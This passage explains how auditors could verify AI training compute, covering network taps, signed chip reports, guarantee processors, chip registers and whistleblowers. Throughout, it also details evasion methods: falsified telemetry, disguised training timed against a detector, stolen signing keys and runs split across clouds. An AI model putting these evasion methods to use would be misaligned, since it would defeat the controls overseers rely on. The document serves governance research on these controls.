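Cankaya suggests a check that could help with idle chips. The auditor fills a chip's memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A chip that must store this data has no room for a model. Filling the memory of a large group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours. The auditor must also rule out that another machine is storing the data and supplying the answers. Response times might reveal this, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell one server's memory from another's.

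Training is harder to monitor than inference because the chips constantly exchange data. The sealed area would have to include the whole training cluster, or the auditor would need taps inside it. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on the outside links would add less than 0.01% to the cost of a data centre. Internal taps would add about 0.2–1.5%, and would probably have to sample the traffic instead of recording all of it. Passive splitters also don't work on the copper cables that carry data over short distances.

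All of this depends on the gateway being the only way in or out. Guards and inspectors would have to control who enters, check the cables and look for radio signals and other hidden channels. They would also need to know that the site exists. A reader of the online version pointed out that chip tracking would still have to be trustworthy, and Cankaya agreed and called it a separate problem.

Nobody has yet tested the gateway at full scale. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that handled about 39 Mbit/s. They estimate that a site with 100,000 chips could send out 40 gigabytes a second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Similar components already work at high speed. Other researchers have built devices that rewrite packets at 100 Gbit/s, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of taps to record the timing of its traffic. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration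 in a few months, starting with one AI server, one gateway and one verification server.

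## Do chips that sign their own records remove the need for trusted software?

The gateway records data at the edge of the building, but the operations take place inside the chips. A chip could count its own operations and sign the total, so the operator couldn't change it afterwards. Engineers call such a signed statement an attestation.

### How a chip signs a report

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines how attestation could work for training compute. Suppose chip 0417 from the ledger example has to report one hour of work.

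1. The chip holds a private key, which never leaves it. The auditor receives the matching public key in advance, with a certificate from the manufacturer confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. When the chip starts, it hashes its firmware, the low-level program that controls it.
3. A meter inside the chip counts the operations.
4. The chip uses its private key to sign the firmware hash, the count of 1.44 × 10¹⁸ and a random number that the auditor has just sent.
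5. The auditor checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the firmware hash with that of an approved version.

If the operator changes the count after signing, the signature no longer matches. Installing different firmware changes the hash, and the random number stops the operator from resending an old report. The meter would ideally run in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that keeps its code and data out of reach of the machine's other software, including the owner's.

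dotmagazine's *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) describes attestation as "verifiable hardware-level proof". But a valid signature proves only that a genuine key signed the report. The auditor still has to trust that the chip measured its firmware honestly, and that the approved firmware counts correctly.

### Honest readings and forged ones

Chips already provide useful readings without any signature. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that NVIDIA's chips report as standard, including power, temperature and memory use. These were recorded once a second in 1,404 runs on nine models of chip. A program trained on the readings distinguished AI training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training.

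Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and improving the program to detect them. They tested it on each of 20 families of disguise after training it on the others, and its average accuracy was 92.2%. It detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training that used several chips at once. The disguises that were hardest to detect relied on knowledge of the program. In one, the cheat ran a copy of the program and trained only while the copy estimated the probability of training at below 30%. Accuracy against unfamiliar disguises of this type was 43–87%.

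All these figures depend on the readings being genuine. A cloud provider monitoring a tenant can reasonably assume they are, because the tenant doesn't control the provider's operating system. But an operator that owns the machines controls their operating system and can falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their method needs protected counters, signed transmission and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Even with these protections, the program would only recognise training and wouldn't count the operations it used.

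*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) studies how to judge whether a chip is busy from the timing of computations and the behaviour of memory, without relying on the chip's firmware or the manufacturer's counters. These signals are statistical signs of activity, so they could support a count of the compute used but not replace it.

### Firmware that keeps a log

Shavit's 2023 scheme, in which each chip saves snapshots of a model's weights, depends on protected firmware. The firmware interrupts the chip at random moments, because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot. It then hashes the weights and stores the hash in memory that only it can write to. Alternatively, the chip signs the hash, sends it to a server the auditor trusts, and waits for a reply before resuming work.

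For this to work, the chip must reject any firmware without the manufacturer's signature, and the manufacturer must sign only versions that keep the log. The chip must also block rollbacks to older signed versions that don't keep the log. NVIDIA has used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips.

Shavit doesn't expect signatures alone to stop a determined operator, since someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections. Most such attacks damage the chip, so inspectors would examine a random sample for physical signs of tampering, which the operator's software can't erase. But they would find no damage if the manufacturer had signed faulty firmware or secretly helped the operator disable the log.

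### A second processor beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes moving the monitoring to a separate "guarantee processor". Data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, and a tamper-proof enclosure would surround both. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the signing key.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how these processors could count the FLOP for a training run spread over many chips. Each processor would keep a list of the chips whose work contributed to its data, with a FLOP count for each, and send the list with any results.

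Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the processors passed on only a total, A's processor would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. If they pass on a separate count for each chip, A's processor keeps the highest count for each and gets the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take only about 30 MB.

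A developer could try to evade the count by training a model elsewhere and bringing in its weights as "data". Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor check where outside data came from, or having the system delay its use. If each run were limited to 10²⁶ FLOP and each restart took three months, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 30 months.

The count also leaves out work whose results a chip never sends on, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic data. It could therefore fall below the EU's figure, which includes some of that work.

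However, guarantee processors could confirm that chips declared idle were idle, which neither re-execution nor the ledger can do. Together with the signed counts, this would be evidence that no other work ran on chips that have such a processor.

### What happens if the firmware is wrong?

Suppose the approved firmware has an undetected bug that makes it ignore 8-bit operations. A developer performs 4 × 10²³ operations in 16-bit format and another 4 × 10²³ in 8-bit format. Every chip has a genuine key, a valid certificate and the right firmware hash, but the signed total is half the true figure. An auditor who has only the signed reports cannot detect the error.

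The auditor could run a known workload on a chip and compare the chip's count with the known correct count. This would probably expose the 8-bit bug, but not firmware designed to undercount only when a secret pattern appears in the data.

Attestation therefore fails Rivest and Wack's test for software independence, because an undetected error in the firmware can cause an undetectable error in the count. If the chip's protections hold, the auditor no longer has to trust the operator's software, but does have to trust the company that designed the chip, the people who wrote and signed its firmware, and the factory that made it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about records of how a model was trained: "The trust anchor shifts from the artifact to the attestor". An attacker who compromises the attestation system can produce valid records for a sabotaged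 training run.

Chips that sign their own records are most useful when their maker has no stake in the developer's declaration. But Google designs its own AI chips, rents them out and trains models on them. According to dotmagazine, Google's servers also use its own security chip, Titan, to establish their identity. An auditor of Google who relied on attestations from these chips would still be trusting Google.

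Governments may be able to influence manufacturers too. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns that a manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake trusted environment. Outsiders might not be able to detect this, because the fake would have a genuine certificate.

### Is a small component easier to trust?

Supporters of guarantee processors can reply that every audit relies on some equipment, and that a small component is easier to check than a whole data centre's software. Petrie and Aarne argue that a guarantee processor could be simpler than an AI chip, and that its makers could publish the design without giving away trade secrets. Each firmware update could also require approval from several parties, so that none of them could install a false counter alone.

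The component's minimum size depends on its job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a circuit of about 9,000 logic gates that checks whether a chip has a valid operating licence. Checking the chip's arithmetic takes a much larger circuit. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units in NVIDIA's Blackwell chip, so that it doesn't have to rely on the chip's record of its calculations.

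The published weaknesses of trusted execution environments partly support the case for simpler processors. The 2026 survey attributes many of them to mistakes in complex designs. In one flaw, the ÆPIC Leak, processors failed to clear part of an internal register, so attackers could use ordinary software to read leftover secrets and forge attestations without touching the hardware. Such mistakes would be easier to find in a simpler processor with a public design.

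Simplicity helps less against physical attacks. An attacker who briefly disturbs a chip's voltage while it checks a firmware signature may make it accept unsigned firmware. Designers can reduce this risk by repeating the check, but a data centre's owner has plenty of time and equipment to look for another method. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne noted that NVIDIA did not claim that its trusted environment could resist sophisticated physical tampering. They thought such systems might be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a major effort to break them would be hard to hide, but probably could not withstand a capable state with free access to the chips.

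Stronger enclosures exist for small security processors. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four products had the highest rating under a US standard for such devices. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out far more heat.

A developer who stole the signing key from a single weak chip could label secretly trained weights as the product of almost no computing. The developer could then pass those weights to untampered chips, which would carry the false count forward. If only one of 2,000 chips had been tampered with, inspectors who examined 100 at random would have a 5% chance of finding it.

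Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority answer. Like Cankaya's three clusters, this would come closer to software independence, but it wouldn't help if all three processors received the same false data from the AI chip.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concedes that near-perfect trust in such a device would be implausible before people had used it widely. It says early versions would therefore probably need occasional physical inspections and a register of where the chips are.

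### Checking how the chip was made

Publishing a design helps only if the factory builds that design. According to NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), most companies that design chips rely on offshore factories to make them, especially the most advanced chips. Someone at the factory could add a hidden circuit, known as a hardware Trojan, and an update can't remove it from a finished chip.

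Quick electrical tests offer almost no protection against changes that leave a chip's normal behaviour intact, as *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) explains. X-ray imaging and removing a chip's layers one at a time provide much stronger evidence, but are too slow and expensive to use on every chip.

Inspectors could examine a random sample instead, as people do in Scantegrity's print audits. Taking a chip apart destroys it, so nobody can fully examine a chip that will be used. If 1% of 100,000 chips had a hidden circuit that the test could detect, examining 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only ten chips had it, the chance would be about 3%. The test might also miss subtle changes, such as the altered silicon that Cankaya cites.

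*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends combining several safeguards. Manufacturing equipment could block any design other than the published one unless an international representative approved it. Separate organisations would test the chips, and others would compare detailed images of a random sample with the published design. An attacker would then have to tamper with the factory's equipment, get the altered chips sent to a compromised testing centre and hope that none were chosen for imaging.

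Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, also favour several layers of protection. They studied attacks at each stage from design to manufacture and found that no single technique provides enough protection. This matters most when the adversary is a state that can attack more than one stage. They propose the strictest checks for the most important chips, carried out by neutral organisations.

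Suspicion alone could undermine an agreement between rival states. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that states may stop relying on chip monitoring if they think subversion is likely enough, whether or not it has happened. As a last resort, they might switch off their AI chips and let inspectors confirm that the machines have no power.

### What exists today

| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| Power, temperature and activity readings | Standard on NVIDIA's chips, but an operator can falsify them |
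| Signed reports of a chip's identity and firmware | Available from NVIDIA, which also runs a service to check them |
| Signed records of a training job | In development at companies including EQTY Lab and Mithril Security in 2025 |
| Firmware that logs snapshots of weights | Design |
| Guarantee processor in a tamper-proof enclosure | Design, with an early prototype that measures power |
| Signed FLOP count across many chips | Design |

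The chip features now on sale mainly protect customers' data and models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that to check AI rules with these features, auditors would need chips that have them, and would also have to make the features unusually secure and use them in particular ways.

New hardware would take years to reach most data centres. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a built-in guarantee processor would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in leading AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work on them. Adding a processor to existing machines could be faster. In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

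US lawmakers have so far been cautious about the idea. The draft Chip Security Act delays any telemetry requirement until after a feasibility study, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A proposed amendment from June 2026, posted by the House Rules Committee, has a passage on chips diverted to prohibited destinations that covers attempts to disable or deceive "chip security mechanisms".

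## How would an auditor find compute missing from every record?

Signed chip reports, power meters and network taps cover only machines the auditor already knows about. A developer could pass a perfect audit at three data centres while training a larger model at a fourth that the auditor doesn't know about. Scantegrity relies on voter registration to limit the number of votes, and the counterpart for compute is a register of chips. With a complete register, an auditor could calculate the most compute a developer could have used, whatever its logs contain.

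Gaps in a chip register are harder to notice than gaps in a voter register. A voter whose name is missing will complain at the polling station, but the owner of an unlisted chip may have good reason not to report it.

How much a gap matters depends on how many chips are missing and for how long. The table assumes that each hidden H100 performs 400 trillion operations a second and uses 1.6 kilowatts, as in the earlier examples.

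| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.3 MW | 4 years | 40 years |
| 2,000 | 3.2 MW | 145 days | 4 years |
| 5,000 | 8 MW | 58 days | 19 months |
| 30,000 | 48 MW | 10 days | 96 days |

### Following chips from the factory

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres, which may be hard to detect. Developers are also getting better at training one model across many sites. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, so there are few places to start counting. An auditor would first locate the chips, either through owners' reports and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keep them under observation.

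A chip maker's sales records are useful because the operator usually doesn't control them, but they cover only the first sale. A register of owners would have to record every later sale of each chip, with one entry from the seller and one from the buyer. If the seller reports 1,000 chips and the buyer reports 900, the auditor knows to investigate that sale. If both conceal the sale, the chips stay registered to the seller, and an inspector who visits the seller will find too few.

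Chips could also report their own locations. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 600 km away. The operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. Replies to several servers narrow down the area.

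This method reveals only a chip's general location, which helps owners who want to keep their sites secret. Its main weakness is the signing key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location, for example by having another machine answer from the approved site. A chip that never answers may be broken, switched off or stolen, so someone has to go and look for it.

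Inspectors can find unrecorded compute without new technology. They would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They need to pick serial numbers from the register and look for those chips, which will reveal any that have gone. They also need to pick chips in the building and look them up in the register, which will reveal any that the owner never declared. This second check would expose the 200 H100s missing from the ledger in the example if they were in the same building as the others. Neither check helps with a building that the inspectors don't know about.

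### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience with a similar problem. A plant that handles plutonium keeps accounts of its material, and inspectors check whether they balance:

unexplained difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

For example, a plant might start the year with 1,000 kg, receive 400 kg, ship 380 kg and finish with a measured stock of 1,016 kg. That leaves 4 kg unexplained. An honest plant can also have a discrepancy, because nobody can measure liquids, powders and scrap exactly.

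Inspectors therefore compare the difference with the expected measurement error. If the standard error is 3 kg and they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they investigate any difference above about 4.9 kg, so the 4 kg would pass. A theft would have to reach about 9.9 kg for inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting it, which is more than the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

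Errors are a bigger problem at large plants. The IAEA expects an error of about 1% at plants that separate plutonium from used fuel. If such a plant handles 8,000 kg a year, the error is about 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras.

Chips are much easier to count than plutonium because each is a separate object with a serial number, so in principle the unexplained difference should be zero. But a country could hide working chips by reporting them as failed. Suppose it has a million H100s and reports that 3% of them failed during the year. If those 30,000 chips were working in a hidden site, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months. Inspectors would have to collect the failed chips or watch the owners destroy them.

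Checking that accounts balance doesn't reveal material that was never recorded. In the 1980s, Iraq pursued a secret programme to enrich uranium while the IAEA was inspecting its declared material. Inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997, the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which countries can sign to give inspectors more information and wider access to look for undeclared activities as well.

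The comparison fails when the auditor moves from chips to operations. Chip-hours also have to balance:

available chip-hours = declared work + idle time + covert work

In the ledger example, the provider could have used the 262,000 chip-hours it marked idle for covert work. The auditor can't check this with a later count, because operations leave no stock to measure, whereas a nuclear inspector can measure the closing stock again because the material is still there.

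A missing chip also matters more the longer it stays missing. A stolen 8 kg of plutonium is still 8 kg a year later, but 2,000 hidden H100s can perform another 2 × 10²⁴ operations every month. An auditor therefore can't decide how many missing chips matter without also deciding how quickly inspectors must find them.

### Looking for large sites

A site with 30,000 H100s needs about 48 megawatts, along with a substation and a large cooling system. Satellite images can show the construction, and the electricity company will know about the connection. A site with 5,000 chips needs only about 8 megawatts, which is not unusual for a factory. An operator could put the chips in an existing industrial building or run them on its own generators.

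Six such sites would hold the same 30,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run, and that a developer trying to break an agreement would probably spread its work this way. Satellite images and electricity connections are therefore more useful for finding the sites developers would build without a rule than the ones they would build to evade it.

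Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think satellites and intelligence gathering can show a country's activities in broad terms, such as how much it is investing in computing or electricity. They expect these methods to be less useful for checking what the computers do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger evidence.

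### People who know about a hidden site

Employees can reveal hidden chips, secret sites or false records, even where no instrument covers them. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to use what employees know: programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are relatively simple and have precedents. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's consent, but their findings may be hard for outsiders to check.

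The chance that a whistleblower reveals a hidden site depends on how many people know about it and how loyal they are. If 50 people know and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a year, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. With five people, the chance falls to 10%. The real chance could be much lower, because an operator would choose people it trusted and could punish anyone who talked. Interviews might expose contradictions in staff accounts, but their usefulness depends on how well the staff can lie.

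A whistleblower's report also differs from Scantegrity's evidence in that outsiders can't recompute it. It is most useful for telling inspectors where to look.

### One run in several clouds

A developer can conceal the size of a training run without hiding any chips if nobody adds up the records. In the earlier example of a run split equally among four providers, every chip could be on the register and every record true, yet no provider would know that the run had crossed California's threshold.

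A shared run identifier could connect different providers' records. A central body would issue a number before training starts, the developer would give it to every provider, and each provider would report its chip-hours and estimated operations under that number. Everyone would first have to agree on what counts as one run. Otherwise, the developer could describe four stages of training as four separate models and request four numbers.

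The central body would therefore also have to add up the work for each customer. Providers would have to identify the company behind each account, its parent company and its affiliates, since a developer could rent chips through several subsidiaries. The total would include unrelated work, so it would be an upper limit on the compute for any one model. If the total was above the legal threshold, the developer would have to account for the difference.

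An auditor could also look for weights that moved between providers. Each provider would record a hash of the weights that enter or leave its cloud, and a match between two providers' hashes would show that the two jobs were connected. The developer could prevent a match by changing a single number before moving the weights, so the lack of one would prove nothing. The developer would therefore have to show where its starting weights came from, perhaps by letting an auditor re-run the first steps.

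The reporting threshold matters too. If providers report only customers who use at least 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer could reach 10²⁶ by staying just below the threshold at each of eleven providers. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ would force it to use more than a hundred. But about 1,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in a month, so the central body would also receive reports on many customers who have nothing to do with leading AI models.

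Some providers sell access to chips that they rent from other providers. If both companies reported the same chip-hours, the total would count them twice. Reporting the chips' serial numbers would solve this and let the central body compare the reports with the chip register.

Providers may not want competitors or governments to know how much each customer buys. They could hide their figures with random numbers that cancel out in the total. If one provider adds 700 to its figure and another subtracts 700, the central body gets the correct total without learning either figure. If several providers shared random numbers in pairs, none could work out another's figure from the total. The total is still only as reliable as the figures the providers enter.

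This depends on providers that answer to the central body. If one of the four is in a country that doesn't take part, a quarter of the run will be missing.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a physical restriction that would make some divided runs impractical. Inspectors would let chips in groups of, say, 128 exchange data quickly with each other but only very slowly with anything outside the group. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and each token takes four bytes, the whole group needs only about one megabyte a second to send its answers. At that rate, sending the 16-bit weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take more than nine days. The group could serve users but could hardly join other groups in ordinary training, where chips exchange results about once a second. Training methods that exchange less data would weaken this protection.

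### Current rules on chips and cloud customers

Existing rules leave large gaps for an auditor of training compute because they mainly try to keep US technology from certain foreign customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identities of foreign customers, in addition to the reporting duty under Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked.

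A US rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent company is based, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips.

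To follow the rule, a data centre's operator needs to know who ultimately owns its customers and roughly how much compute it supplies to them. This is much of what a central body would need to add up training runs split between providers. But the licence requirement depends on where the customer is based, so it doesn't produce a total for an American developer that uses four American clouds.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Exports to qualifying US-based companies there are exempt, but the exporter must report them. These reports could eventually contribute to a chip register.

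Congress is considering tracking chips more directly. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would add a version of the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Within a year, exported AI chips would need a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The Commerce Department could choose among options that include periodic inspections, statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips, and location checks based on response times. The department could also record each exported chip's location and current user.

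That record would be the closest thing to a voter register for chips, but the proposal makes it optional and exempts chips inside the United States. A developer with all its data centres in Texas wouldn't appear in it. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, Rehman (2026) argues that the record should be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty. Rehman also objects that inspections need only be "periodic". Unless they are random or at very short notice, an owner could move evidence before the inspectors arrive.

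Reports conflict on whether the chip industry thinks location checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said NVIDIA had told him privately that it could implement them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). NVIDIA, a member of the association, did not confirm his account.

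On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which would require businesses to track their chips. A former White House official said it would also require licences for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House had not yet voted on the bill.

Other governments collect parts of the same information. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits to export or re-export advanced US-made AI chips. The EU requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their size and energy use, unless they serve only defence or civil protection. A few hundred H100s would reach that threshold, but the operator supplies the figures, and they don't show how many AI chips the site contains.

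### How long would a complete check take to build?

Harack and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart consider international agreements, where a government might help hide the chips. Their conclusions aren't fully independent, because Scher also contributed to Harack and colleagues' report, and Miles Brundage contributed to both that report and Baker's.

Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that it would be possible after five years of serious effort. One of their schemes needs purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre that both sides have checked and can use to analyse confidential information. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about the short term. They think governments could probably verify many agreements very soon, given strong political will and some cooperation from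 the countries under inspection, but they say the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research.

Much of the difference comes from how much access each team expects inspectors to have. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Harack and colleagues assume that an agreement may have to cover secret work by armies and intelligence agencies, which would probably resist that much access.

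Baker and colleagues give no comparable date in their overall findings. They think interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They count national intelligence as one of six approaches that could each verify compliance if fully developed, although they call its effectiveness unclear. Harack and colleagues expect less from national intelligence, because states can't reliably learn the details of each other's computing.

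The teams also differ on how small a site can be and still matter. Baker and colleagues limit their study to uses of thousands of chips for several months, though these chips may be scattered. Harack and colleagues assume that training across many sites will become almost as efficient as training in one place, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres too. If so, finding all the large buildings would not be enough, and the auditor would depend much more on the chip register.

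Scher and Thiergart say governments need to start tracking existing chips early. A factory can register new chips as it makes them, but for chips already sold, the auditor has to reconstruct years of sales, transfers and scrapping from records that the owners may control.
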